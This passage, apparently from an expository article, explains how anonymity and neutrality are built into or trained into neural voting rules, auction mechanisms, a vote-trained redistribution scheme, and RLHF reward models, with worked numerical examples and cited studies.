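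This averaging makes the embedding network anonymous for every setting of its weights, but not neutral. The network treats "Ruth, Omar, Leila" and "Omar, Ruth, Leila" as different words, and nothing in its design ensures that swapping Ruth and Omar on every ballot also swaps them in the result.

In the first experiment, the networks learned from simulated elections labelled with the winners under plurality, the Borda count or the Copeland rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests. All three rules are anonymous and neutral. Hornischer and Terzopoulou then tested each network on 400 new elections, trying 50 random reorderings of the voters and 50 random renamings of the candidates for each election. A single failure in either set of 50 counted as a violation.

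The networks were accurate but often broke the symmetries. The embedding network trained to copy plurality gave the wrong result in 4.6% of elections but violated neutrality in 19.5%. The other two networks also had large losses of anonymity. Results were similar whether the simulated voters ranked candidates at random or had related preferences. The impossibility of always naming one winner does not explain these failures, because the networks could declare ties, as the rules they copied do.

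The 19.5% figure partly reflects how strict the test is, since an election fails if even one of its 50 random renamings changes the result. The chance that a single random renaming changes the result is between about 0.4% and 9.2%. The lower figure assumes that each failing election failed only once in its 50 trials (19.5% / 50). The upper figure follows because a renaming can expose a violation only if the network is wrong about the original election or the renamed one. Every ranking was equally likely in these elections, so a renamed election was as likely to occur as the original. The network therefore had a 4.6% chance of being wrong about each, and at most a 4.6% + 4.6% = 9.2% chance of being wrong about at least one.

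Hornischer and Terzopoulou acknowledge that the results can seem surprisingly good or bad, depending on one's expectations. The strict measure matters if someone can choose the order in which the candidates appear. In about a fifth of elections, an official who tried 50 orders in advance would find one that changed the result. The test can also miss violations, since seven candidates have 5,040 possible orders.

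### Relabelled elections saved data but did not add fairness

The second experiment tested data augmentation. Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained a network on simulated elections, copied it, and continued training both networks. One received relabelled versions of elections it had already seen, and the other received the same number of new elections. In another version, they mixed new and relabelled elections in different proportions throughout training.

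Extra relabelled elections could improve neutrality, but not reliably more than the same number of new ones. The convolutional and embedding networks were almost always less neutral with relabelled elections than with new ones, while results for the multilayer perceptron were mixed. When the researchers varied the proportions of relabelled and new elections, neutrality with no relabelled elections was nearly always the best or tied for the best. Reordering the voters did not reliably improve anonymity either.

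Augmentation reduced the number of new elections needed for training. The multilayer perceptron and the embedding network were almost as accurate when only 10% of their training elections were new and the rest were renamed copies. This would help anyone with few real ballots.

The comparison put augmentation at a disadvantage because the alternative was an unlimited supply of new simulated elections. When simulated voters choose rankings at random, new elections already favour no candidate on average, and they are more varied than relabelled copies. A researcher with a few hundred real elections does not have that alternative. Even so, the experiment gives no reason to assume that neutral training data produce a neutral network.

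Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2026), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, mix the two approaches. Their network, which elects committees of several winners, takes tables of counts as input, so anonymity is built in. For neutrality, they rely on randomly renaming the candidates in the training data. They break ties between equally good committees by a fixed order of the candidates, so some of the "correct" answers used for training favour candidates who come earlier in that order.

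### Penalties and group averaging

In the third experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou gave the networks no rule to copy. They trained them directly on penalties for breaking voting principles, in elections with at most 55 voters and five candidates. To penalise a lack of anonymity, they drew N random reorderings of the voters, g₁ to g_N, and computed

L = (1/N) Σ KL(f(x), f(gᵣx))

Here f(x) is the network's output for the original ballots, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty is zero if reordering the voters does not change the network's output.

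Other penalties covered three more principles. Under the Condorcet principle, a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head must be the only winner. The Pareto principle here is the efficiency requirement in Moulin's result. Independence requires that a losing candidate not become a winner unless some voter changes the order of that candidate and a current winner. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that anonymity, Pareto and independence conflict, so no rule can satisfy every principle in every election. A last penalty discouraged the networks from electing nobody, which would have satisfied several principles trivially.

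After training with the anonymity penalty, the multilayer perceptron passed the anonymity test in 77.8% of elections. The embedding network passed in 100% without needing the penalty. It also trained faster, in about two hours on a laptop, compared with five and a half for the multilayer perceptron.

The researchers made all three designs perfectly neutral by group averaging over every renaming of the candidates, which takes at most 120 runs per election with five candidates. The averaging also raised the multilayer perceptron's anonymity score to 89.2% but did not guarantee anonymity.

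Averaging over the voters in the same way is impossible in practice, since 55 voters can be ordered in about 10⁷³ ways. Hornischer and Terzopoulou instead tried averaging over a sample of 120 combinations, each reordering the voters and renaming the candidates. This gave the multilayer perceptron almost the same anonymity score as averaging over the candidates alone, but no longer guaranteed neutrality. The table shows the percentage of elections that passed each test when simulated voters ranked candidates at random.

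| Rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Average of five principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 77.8 | 75.8 | 77.1 |
| Multilayer perceptron, averaged over all candidate orders | 89.2 | 100 | 85.3 |
| Multilayer perceptron, averaged over a sample of voter and candidate orders | 89.8 | 86.8 | 81.7 |
| Embedding network | 100 | 72.5 | 81.7 |
| Embedding network, averaged over all candidate orders | 100 | 100 | 87.6 |
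| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 88.6 |

The best network combined built-in anonymity with complete averaging over the candidates. It came close to Stable Voting, a recent human-designed rule that had the highest average of the 16 existing rules compared. Averaged over five runs of the test, the network scored slightly higher, 88.5 against 88.1. It also did better than Stable Voting when simulated voters preferred the candidates closest to them on a two-dimensional map, but worse with two other kinds of electorate.

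These differences are too small to show that either rule is better. The averages also count every principle equally. In the repeated test, the network satisfied independence more often than Stable Voting, by 45.9% to 40.5%, but when one candidate beat every other head-to-head, the network failed to elect that candidate about 3% of the time. Stable Voting always elects such a candidate, and people can follow its steps. A committee that cares about either advantage has little reason to prefer the network.

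### A network that treats candidates alike too

Averaging over every order becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows. Li, Shah and Giusti (2026), in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, avoid this averaging by building both symmetries into a graph neural network. Their graph has one point for each voter and one for each candidate, with a line joining every voter to every candidate. The line from a voter to Ruth carries the score that voter gives her. Each point is initially labeled only "voter" or "candidate".

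The network then works in rounds. In each round, every point receives a message along each of its lines, adds up the messages and updates its own numbers. All the lines use the same function to compute messages, and all the points use the same function to update. In the first round, Ruth's point can add up the scores that voters gave her, and each voter's point collects the scores that voter gave to every candidate. In the next round, Ruth's point can receive information about how her scores compare with her rivals'. After four rounds, the network converts the candidates' numbers into probabilities of winning.

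Exchanging two voters only exchanges two points with the same starting label, so every candidate's probability stays the same. If the candidates are renamed, each keeps its probability under its new name. Li and colleagues prove that the network is anonymous and neutral for every setting of its weights, and the same weights work for any number of voters and candidates. Like any rule with both symmetries, the network cannot break every tie.

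Li and colleagues trained the network to copy five voting rules in elections with at most 50 voters and ten candidates. They then tested it on elections with 75 voters and 15 candidates, and on elections with 100 voters and 20 candidates. They also trained several *Deep Sets* networks, which could not accept extra candidates, so their test was easier, with 75 voters and ten candidates. The table shows how often the networks named the right winner.

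| Rule copied | Best *Deep Sets* network, 10 candidates | Graph network, 15 candidates | Graph network, 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 83% | 99% | 92% |
| Borda count | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Copeland | 45% | 76% | 78% |
| Minimax (best result in one's worst head-to-head contest) | 45% | 73% | 70% |
| Single transferable vote (eliminate the last candidate and transfer votes) | 42% | 53% | 49% |

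Li and colleagues suggest that the graph network did better because it did not have to use capacity to learn neutrality. That is plausible, but the designs differ in other ways, and these *Deep Sets* networks may have been unusually weak. Anil and Bao's *Deep Sets* network, which had at least ten times as many adjustable numbers, scored 96% on the Borda count. Despite its symmetry, the graph network named the wrong winner under the single transferable vote about half the time when there were 20 candidates.

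The design can also impose more symmetry than anyone asked for. Suppose that seven voters each approve of two candidates, as follows:

AB, BC, CA, DE, EF, FG, GD

Every candidate has two approvals, but three voters support the group A, B and C, while four support the group D, E, F and G. An anonymous and neutral rule could reasonably favor the larger group. The graph network cannot, because each candidate's point receives the same collection of messages in every round. Each candidate has two approving voters and five others, and all the voters' points look alike too, so the network must give every candidate a chance of one in seven. This example contradicts the paper's theorem that a sufficiently powerful network of this kind can approximate any such rule. The loss may rarely matter in practice, but a committee that wanted to distinguish the two groups would need a different design.

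### What still needed training

Sharing weights can secure anonymity and neutrality because both compare an election with a relabelled copy of itself. Many other requirements compare elections that are not relabelled copies. Monotonicity, for example, requires that if a voter raises Ruth's score, Ruth's chance of winning must not fall. Swapping voters or candidates cannot turn the election before that change into the election after it.

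Designers can sometimes build in such a requirement by other means. To guarantee the Condorcet principle, Li and colleagues propose choosing winners only from the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group head to head. If Ruth beats every other candidate, she is the only member. The restriction depends only on how many voters prefer each candidate in each pair, so it preserves both symmetries.

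For monotonicity they used a penalty. If pⱼ is candidate j's chance of winning and sᵢⱼ is the score that voter i gives to j, monotonicity requires

∂pⱼ / ∂sᵢⱼ ≥ 0

for every voter and candidate. The penalty adds up the sizes of any negative values. It reduced violations in a network that was learning the single transferable vote, which is not itself monotonic, without making the network less accurate. As with any penalty, violations may remain in other elections. Matone and colleagues likewise used a penalty to make networks more resistant to the no-show paradox, in which voters get a result they prefer by staying at home.

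Strategic voting is a harder problem. A voter who prefers Leila might give Omar the top score because only he can stop Ruth. Suppose a rule for three or more candidates always names one winner, lets every candidate win under some set of ballots and has no dictator. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that such a rule will sometimes reward a dishonest ballot. As An and Du note, the theorem also applies to neural networks. Researchers can measure how often manipulation succeeds and train a network to make it rarer, but no design can eliminate it without giving up one of the other conditions.

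Li and colleagues trained their voting network against a second network that cast strategic ballots for about 20% of voters. The second network learned to increase the benefit to each of those voters, while the voting network learned to elect candidates who benefited the electorate as a whole. The voting network remained anonymous and neutral.

The researchers then froze the voting network and trained a new set of strategic voters against it. When those voters knew only their own preferences, the frozen network consistently produced better results for the electorate than one trained only on honest ballots. When they knew everyone's preferences, it was resilient in six of nine tests. When they knew who would win if everyone voted honestly, it was no longer robust. It treated voters who cast the same ballot alike, but better-informed voters could still gain at others' expense. The electorate's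 welfare stayed high only if the researchers kept retraining the network, which in a real election would mean changing the voting rule as voters learned to exploit it.

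## Auctions with the same rules for every bidder

Some voters in the simulated elections got better results by misreporting what they wanted. Bidders in an auction have a similar incentive, because the seller does not know what an item is worth to them and a low bid may save them money. An auction designer therefore has to give bidders a reason to be honest as well as treat them alike. The designer's goal is also usually measured in money, so we can calculate what equal treatment costs.

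Ruth and Omar both want a painting. The auction rule uses their bids to choose a winner, perhaps by lot, and to set a payment for each of them. A bidder's gain is what the painting is worth to them, if they win it, minus what they pay. An auction is truthful if nobody can increase their gain by bidding something other than their real value, whatever the others bid. It is symmetric if swapping the bids swaps the outcomes and payments. This symmetry is an equivariance, though economists often call it anonymity.

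### When equal treatment costs nothing

Suppose the painting's value to each bidder is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. The seller offers it to Ruth for £50 and, if she refuses, to Omar for £50. Neither bidder can change the price, so neither has a reason to lie. The painting sells three times in four, for an average revenue of £37.50. But Ruth has an advantage because she gets the first offer.

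The seller can remove this advantage without losing money:

1. Swap the bidders' places, so that Omar has first refusal. Honesty is still best, because each bidder now faces the terms that the other faced before.
2. Compare the revenues. Ruth's and Omar's values follow the same distribution, so the swapped auction also earns £37.50 on average.
3. Toss a coin to decide which version to run. Honesty is best however the coin lands, so it is best before the toss too. The expected revenue is the average of £37.50 and £37.50.
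4. Check the symmetry. Swapping the two bids now swaps the bidders' chances of winning and their expected payments.

With more bidders, the seller picks one of their possible orders at random. This is group averaging, with the average treated as a lottery. If the seller starts from the most profitable truthful auction, the resulting symmetric auction is just as profitable. Rahme, Jelassi and colleagues (2021) give the general proof in *A Permutation-Equivariant Neural Network Architecture For Auction Design*. It also covers relabelling the items when the items' values are interchangeable.

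Applying the argument to a poor auction does not improve it. In a second-price auction with a £50 reserve, the higher bidder wins if they bid at least £50, and pays the larger of £50 and the other bid. That auction would earn about £41.67 here.

Averaging can also change the format of the auction. In *On asymmetric reserve prices*, Kotowski (2018) found that in first-price auctions, where the winner pays their own bid, unequal reserve prices earn the seller more than the best common one for some distributions of values, even though the bidders are alike. The seller could restore symmetry by assigning the reserve prices at random before the bidding, but the auction would no longer have a single reserve price.

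When the bidders differ, step 2 fails. Suppose that Ruth's value lies between £200 and £400 and Omar's between £100 and £200, with all values in each range equally likely. The seller offers the painting to Ruth for £250, which she accepts three times in four, and otherwise sells it to Omar for £100. The average revenue is £212.50. If the seller swaps their roles, Omar always refuses to pay £250 and Ruth gets the painting for £100. If the seller tosses a coin to choose between the two versions, neither bidder has a reason to lie, but the average revenue is only £156.25.

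### A network built to treat bidders alike

In 1981, the economist Roger Myerson found the most profitable auction for a single item. Researchers know the most profitable auction for several items in only a few cases, so some train neural networks to search for good ones. RegretNet, a general-purpose network from 2019, takes a table of bids with a row for each bidder and a column for each item. It learns to increase revenue while reducing regret. Regret is the most a bidder could gain by lying when the other bids stay fixed, so it is zero in a truthful auction.

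RegretNet is worse at preserving symmetry than at raising revenue. Rahme and colleagues trained it on 500,000 simulated auctions with four similar bidders and five similar items, then relabelled the bidders and items in every possible way. For the same bids, the highest and lowest revenue typically differed by 3.8% to 15% of the estimated best revenue. In auctions with six bidders and ten items, the bidders could cost the seller more than 8% of revenue by agreeing to appear in the order worst for the seller.

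Their alternative, EquivariantNet, extends the *Deep Sets* layer to the rows and columns of a table. In its simplest form, the layer replaces each entry with

σ(w₁ × this bid + w₂ × average bid for this item + w₃ × this bidder's average bid + w₄ × average of all bids + w₅)

where σ is a fixed curve. Because every entry shares the same five weights, the layer is equivariant for both bidders and items.

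EquivariantNet stacks these layers in three parts, which compute whether each item sells, who gets it, and what fraction of its expected value each bidder pays. This fraction can't exceed one, so an honest bidder never expects to lose money by taking part. Symmetry and this protection are built into the network, but it learns to encourage honest bidding from a penalty on regret during training.

With one bidder and two items, EquivariantNet earned 0.551, while the best truthful auction earns 0.550. It could slightly exceed that maximum because its regret was 0.00013 instead of zero. RegretNet can also earn nearly the maximum, but it did not find an exactly symmetric auction, as EquivariantNet did. Rahme and colleagues do not present higher revenue as their main advance.

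EquivariantNet also needed less data. When the researchers trained both networks on 20 examples with two bidders and two items, both did well on those examples, but only EquivariantNet did well on new ones. After training with one bidder and five items, it also worked well with two to ten items. A version trained with two bidders and three items worked with two to six items. However, the network did not generalise well when the number of *bidders* changed, despite its symmetry and shared weights.

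The symmetry did not noticeably reduce revenue even in a test where the two items' values followed very different distributions. EquivariantNet earned 3.98 and RegretNet 3.96, although EquivariantNet's regret was higher, at 0.0081 against 0.0056. One likely reason for the similar revenue is that the bids show which item is which, so the network could treat the items differently without labels.

*Benefits of Permutation-Equivariance in Auction Mechanisms* (2022) gives another reason to average a learned auction over bidder orders when it is only roughly truthful. If bidders are alike, averaging leaves expected revenue unchanged and cannot increase expected regret. Suppose Ruth could gain £4 by bidding too high if the network listed her first, or £4 by bidding too low if it listed her second. Without knowing her position, she has to choose one lie, which may hurt her in the other position.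 In experiments, RegretNet earned more revenue at the same regret when it was averaged, either during training or only afterwards.

Later designers have also built in honest bidding. According to *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (2026), a 2024 system called GemNet was the first to be exactly truthful, handle several bidders and items, and be flexible enough to represent the most profitable auctions. It uses the other bidders' bids to give each bidder a menu of items and prices, then selects the entry that is best according to that bidder's own bid. Lying cannot improve a bidder's menu and can only lead to a worse choice. The selections for two bidders might include the same item, so GemNet penalises such conflicts in training and, according to *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (2026), removes any that remain in a separate optimisation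 step.

GemNet's revenue is a lower limit on what the best truthful auction can earn. The 2026 work on duality adds a way to calculate an upper limit, so a designer can see how much revenue an auction might be missing. Some newer systems for harder problems still produce auctions that are only approximately truthful. One example is *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026), which lets people bid on bundles and balances revenue, efficiency and fairness.

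### How a symmetric auction can favour one bidder

Real bidders often differ, and a seller may know a lot about them from past auctions. California and Michigan have banned preferential treatment by race, sex or ethnicity in government procurement. A common proposal for enforcing such bans is to require anonymous auction rules.

If bidders could write names on their bids, this requirement would be easy to evade. A form could ask for a name and a value, and the rule could favor whoever wrote "Omar". The rule would still be symmetric, because swapping the completed forms would swap the outcomes. If Ruth also wrote "Omar", the seller could fine them both.

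Deb and Pai (2017) show in *Discrimination via Symmetric Auctions* that a seller can do almost as much when each sealed bid is a single number. In the auctions they consider, the highest bid above a reserve wins and one payment formula applies to everyone. Their example uses the same value ranges as the example of unequal bidders above, £200 to £400 for Ruth and £100 to £200 for Omar.

To earn the most, the seller should compare the bidders' virtual values, which adjust each value for the discounts needed to keep bidders honest. If a bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, the virtual value is twice the actual value minus the top of the range. Ruth's value of £250 gives her a virtual value of £100, and Omar's £180 gives him £160, so the painting should go to Omar. The auction that earns the most openly uses a different formula for each bidder.

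Deb and Pai get the same result from a symmetric rule by making it worthwhile for both bidders to bid their virtual values. Ruth's bids then range evenly from £0 to £400 and Omar's from £0 to £200. The higher bid wins, and both bidders, including the loser, pay according to this table, in which b is the bidder's own bid in hundreds of pounds:

| Own bid | If the rival bids under £100 | If the rival bids £100 or more |
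|---|---|---|
| Up to £200 | Pay 5b/2 + b²/4 hundred pounds | Receive b/2 hundred pounds |
| Over £200 | Pay £250 | Pay £250 |

Suppose someone bids £200. They pay £600 if the rival bids under £100, and receive £100 otherwise. Ruth knows that her rival is Omar, who bids under £100 half the time. Omar knows that his rival is Ruth, who does so only a quarter of the time. Their expected payments are therefore:

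- Ruth: ½ × £600 − ½ × £100 = £250
- Omar: ¼ × £600 − ¾ × £100 = £75

The rule is the same whoever makes a bid. Each bidder's payment depends on the rival's bid, and because Omar and Ruth face different rivals, the same terms are better for Omar. Deb and Pai chose the payments so that each bid gives a bidder the same chance of winning, at the same expected price, as that bidder would have had in the best openly discriminatory auction. Bidders did best in that auction by reporting their true values, so they do best here by bidding their virtual values, provided that the other bidder does the same. If Omar bids over £200 instead, Ruth will often have bid over £200 too. That never happens if both bidders follow the plan, so the seller can deter Omar by attaching a large penalty to that pair of bids.

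The rule is symmetric, since swapping the bids would swap the bidders' outcomes, but the results are unequal because Ruth and Omar bid differently. If the painting is worth £200 to Ruth, she bids £0 and has no chance of winning. If it is worth £200 to Omar, he bids £200 and wins half the time. Overall, Omar wins one auction in four, although the painting is never worth more to him than to Ruth. The seller earns about £217 on average, compared with £200 from a second-price auction with the best single reserve price.

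### What the seller still cannot do

Deb and Pai's general theorem covers any plan that turns each bidder's value into a score and gives the item to the bidder with the highest score. The seller can use a different formula for each bidder, as long as a higher value never lowers the score. A symmetric auction can reproduce the winner and the expected payments of almost every such plan, including the most profitable one. Azrieli and Jain (2018), in *Symmetric mechanism design*, reach a similar conclusion for economic mechanisms in general.

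The plan can fail only if two bidders' scores follow exactly the same distribution. Both bidders then face the same odds, so the same bid must cost them the same. Suppose that Omar's value is between £0 and £100, Ruth's is between £100 and £200, and the seller wants to add £100 to Omar's bid. Their scores would have the same distribution, but Ruth would need to pay more than Omar for the same score, so no symmetric auction can do this. A subsidy of £99 or £101 would be possible, so the theorem rules out the one subsidy that would exactly level the two bidders' chances but allows many that would not.

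In practice the seller's power is more limited. Both bidders have to know the distributions of values and work out complicated bids, and they might settle on a different pattern of bidding from what the seller planned. They may also refuse to join an auction that can charge Ruth £600 for a painting worth £300 to her, or charge someone who wins nothing.

A regulator could stop the plan in the example by banning payments to or from losers. Whenever either bidder wins with a bid of up to £200, the losing bid is equally likely to be anything from zero to the winning bid, so the bet no longer distinguishes between the two bidders. At £200, Ruth wins twice as often as Omar, so her expected payment would have to be twice his, but the plan requires £250 and £75. However, Deb and Pai find that with two bidders the ban blocks only exceptional plans, and a slight change in the distribution of bids is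 usually enough to get around the ban. Requiring payments to rise steadily with bids, or never to leave a bidder worse off, also prevents the seller from always earning the maximum.

### Stronger rules and what they cost

Fugger, Gretschko and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Perfection*, propose a rule that an inspector could check by reading the payment formula. After any auction, each bidder must have been able to get almost the same result as any other bidder, at almost the same price, by changing their own bid. A first-price auction satisfies this rule because a loser could have won by bidding and paying slightly more than the winner did. Deb and Pai's example violates it because the price of a £200 bid depends on the rival.

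An ordinary second-price auction fails too. One bidder could bid an enormous sum while everyone else bids zero, and nobody would have a reason to change. The winner would pay nothing, but anyone who outbid the winner would have to pay that sum.

Under imitation perfection, two bidders with the same value and the same distribution of values always have the same expected gain. For bidders with different distributions, Fugger and colleagues prove that the difference in gains has a limit that shrinks as the distributions become more alike. The rule is compatible with maximum revenue when all the bidders are alike, but when they differ, it is incompatible both with maximum revenue and with always selling to the person who values the item most. The winner's payment can depend only on the winner's own bid, so two people with the same value will bid differently if they expect different competition.

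In *Optimal Discrimination-free Auctions*, Chen and Knyazev (2025) impose symmetry on the result instead. Swapping two bidders' *values*, not just their bids, must swap their outcomes. They show that the most profitable auction meeting this condition is a second-price auction with a flexible reserve price that depends on the losing bids. Losing bids help set the reserve because they suggest who lost, and therefore who won and how much the winner might pay.

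For example, suppose that the painting is always worth £50 to Omar, and is equally likely to be worth £100 or nothing to Ruth. No fixed reserve price can earn more than £50 on average. But the seller could set the reserve at £50 when the losing bid is zero and £100 when it is £50. If bidders are willing to pay their full value, Omar pays £50 half the time and Ruth pays £100 the other half, for an average of £75. That is the painting's average value to whichever bidder values it more, so the condition costs the seller nothing here. However, neither bidder gains anything, and the seller has still used the bids to infer which bidder is which.

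The condition becomes costly when the bidders have the same possible values. Suppose the painting is worth either £50 or £100 to each of them, with an 80% chance of £100 for Ruth and a 20% chance for Omar. An unrestricted seller would offer it to Ruth for £100 and, if she refused, to Omar for £50, earning £90 on average. A discrimination-free seller cannot reserve the £50 price for Omar. Offering Ruth an equal chance of it would tempt her to understate her value, so the seller does best to charge either bidder £100. The painting then sells 84% of the time and earns £84 on average, which is £6, or about 7%, less than the unrestricted seller earns. The rest of the time it goes unsold, although both bidders would pay £50.

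These calculations assume that the seller cares only about money. Arozamena, Shunda and Weinschelbaum (2012) study a seller who also benefits when certain bidders do well, such as an official with friends among the contractors. They find that, at least under some conditions, a ban on discrimination *raises* expected revenue. Under the ban, the seller can help friends only by lowering the reserve price or entry fee for everyone.

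## A redistribution scheme trained on players' votes

Auction designers can measure success in money, but people who disagree about what share is fair may not agree on any measure of success. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used votes to set the goal instead. Their system divided money among the players of a game. Its structure prevented it from favouring a particular seat, but it learned from votes how to treat rich and poor players.

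### The investment game

Four players play a game of ten rounds. At the start of each round, the head player gets 10 coins. The other three players each get an equal amount, between 2 and 10, that stays fixed throughout the game. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a redistribution scheme divides it among the players.

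Koster and colleagues compared their system with three standard schemes:

- *Strict egalitarian*: everyone gets a quarter of the fund.
- *Libertarian*: each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution.
- *Liberal egalitarian*: players share the fund in proportion to the fraction of their coins that they contributed.

Each scheme has a weakness. Under the strict egalitarian scheme, players can benefit from others' contributions without contributing themselves, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian scheme preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian scheme, head players contributed little when the others were much poorer, which left less to share.

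### What the designers built in and what the votes taught

The new scheme was a graph network, the kind of design Li and colleagues later used for learned voting rules. For each player, the network received the number of coins they were given, the number they contributed, and the ratio of the two. It produced four shares that added up to 1. The network was equivariant, meaning that reordering the players reordered their shares in the same way. As Koster and colleagues note in their preprint, this rules out a policy of never paying Player 2. They also gave the network no memory, so it could not reward or punish anyone for what they did in earlier rounds.

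Training the network against live players would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers built simulated ones. They trained networks to imitate the contributions of about 4,000 people in pilot games. The pilots also showed that votes depended most on how much players received relative to the coins they had been given. For each simulated player, the researchers added up this ratio over ten rounds, giving R_A under scheme A and R_B under scheme B, and set

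P(vote for A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(R_A − R_B)))

They then adjusted the redistribution network to maximise its expected number of votes, out of four, against the liberal egalitarian scheme. That scheme had won a simulated tournament among the standard schemes and mixtures of them.

This total counts everyone's vote equally, but an extra coin raises the chance of a vote more for some players than for others. Suppose a player is equally likely to vote for either of two schemes, and one of them then pays that player four more coins over the game. If the player gets 4 coins a round, R rises by 1 and the chance of a vote for that scheme rises from 50% to 80%. If the player gets 10 coins a round, R rises by 0.4 and the chance rises only to 64%. Training on this total therefore pushed the network to favour poorer players, even apart from their greater number.

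### The scheme that emerged

The learned scheme was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Suppose Ruth has 10 coins, and Omar, Leila and Sam have 4 each. Ruth and Omar contribute everything, while Leila and Sam contribute one coin each. The 16 coins in the fund grow to 25.6. The learned scheme has no simple formula, so the last column uses an approximation that gives nothing to anyone who contributes less than half their coins and divides the fund among the others in the liberal egalitarian way.

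| Player | Coins | Contribution | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian | Learned scheme (rough version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 10 | 6.4 | 16.0 | 10.2 | 12.8 |
| Omar | 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 10.2 | 12.8 |
| Leila | 4 | 1 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Sam | 4 | 1 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0 |

The architecture guaranteed that if Ruth and Omar changed seats, their payments would move with them. But if Ruth contributed only 4 coins, as Omar does, she would have given 40% of what she had and would get much less than he does. This difference in payment results from training.

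A second network shows the separate effects of design and training. Koster and colleagues gave it the same design but trained it with simulated players who pursued only their own earnings. It also ignored seat order, but when players started with unequal amounts, it neglected the head player and paid mainly the other three. Both networks could identify the head player without a seat number because only that player had 10 coins whenever the amounts differed, much as the symmetric auction distinguished Ruth from Omar by their bids.

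The researchers tested the learned scheme on people by having groups play ten rounds under each of two schemes and then vote for the one they wanted in a final paid game. The chance of playing under a scheme equalled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting dishonestly.

| Rival scheme | Votes for the learned scheme |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 (66%) |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 (61%) |
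| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 (55%) |
| Network trained with self-interested simulated players | 421 of 736 (57%) |
| Human referees | 62% |

The referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. Compared with the network, they responded less to contributions and gave poorer players too little credit for generosity.

The learned scheme's narrow lead over the liberal egalitarian scheme depended on how equally coins were divided among the players. When everyone had 10 coins, the learned scheme won 65% of the votes. In the most unequal condition, when three players had only 2 coins each, it won 162 of 372, or 44%. The liberal egalitarian scheme, which is a one-line formula, did at least as well as the network in that condition.

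### When the majority gains at a minority's expense

Maximising votes treats voters alike, but it can still sacrifice some of them. Suppose one scheme has a 54% chance of winning each of four players' votes, for an expected total of 2.16. Another has a 10% chance of winning the head player's vote and a 70% chance of winning each of the others, for a total of 2.2. The second scheme scores higher on the training objective, although it leaves the head player much worse off.

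Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could produce a "tyranny of the majority". They consider the problem less serious in their game, because disadvantaged players outnumber advantaged ones, as in real income distributions. They suggest that designers could add protections for minorities to the training objective, much as laws protect minorities in democracies.

Their defence depends on who is in the majority. With three rich players and one poor one, the same objective could favour the rich, and the researchers did not test the scheme on such groups. The head player was also unusually powerful for a minority of one, because when the second network neglected head players, they soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. A minority with nothing to withhold would lack this protection. That matters more if designers use such methods outside games, and *Deep mechanism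 design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) discusses using them for social and economic policy.

### Language models and the people who rate them

Developers of language models also train them on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from raters' comparisons to score responses, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, write the reward model's loss as a sum over every rater i and every pair in which i preferred response b to response a. With the usual choice of loss, this is

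L = Σᵢ Σ₍a,b₎ log(1 + e^(r(a) − r(b)))

where r is the score. The raters' names do not appear, so the loss stays the same if Ruth and Omar exchange their complete sets of comparisons. But every comparison adds a term, so people who supply more comparisons have more influence.

Suppose Ruth prefers a formal reply to a casual one in 90 comparisons, while Omar and Leila each prefer the casual reply in five. The loss is smallest when the formal reply scores higher by ln(90/10), or about 2.2, even though two of the three raters prefer the casual reply. If the developers divided each rater's terms by the number of comparisons that rater made, the casual reply would lead by ln 2, or about 0.7.

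In some well-known early datasets, a few raters supplied much of the data. Five of the 56 contractors for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, supplied about half of its data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80%. Unequal weights change the result only if prolific raters have different preferences from the rest. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gave each annotator equal weight in a summary of 44 cases, the average for each category changed by less than one point. Theorists sometimes assume equal influence from the start. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), each comparison goes to an annotator drawn uniformly at random.

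In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analyze pooling under the simplifying assumptions that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. They show that a model trained on pooled comparisons then has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery. For each question, the lottery picks a rater with probability equal to their share of the comparisons on it, and follows that rater's choice. In the example, the lottery would pick Ruth nine times in ten.

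Training the model to maximise its score removes even this lottery, and the formal reply always wins. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that a tiny majority can then get its preferred response every time. If support for one of two responses rises from just under half to just over half, the model switches completely to that response. They propose that the model should give a group's favourite response with a probability of at least some fraction of the group's share of the population. Their method estimates the possible shares from the comparisons alone, without knowing who belongs to which group.

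### When equal weights still give the wrong ranking

Equal influence does not ensure that the reward model scores the majority's first choice highest. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the standard loss implicitly combines raters' preferences by the Borda count. Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, with two points for each first place and one for each second. Response B gets seven points and A gets six, so B scores highest although three of the five raters put A first. An and Du add that such averaging can erase rare but important preferences and reward raters who label strategically.

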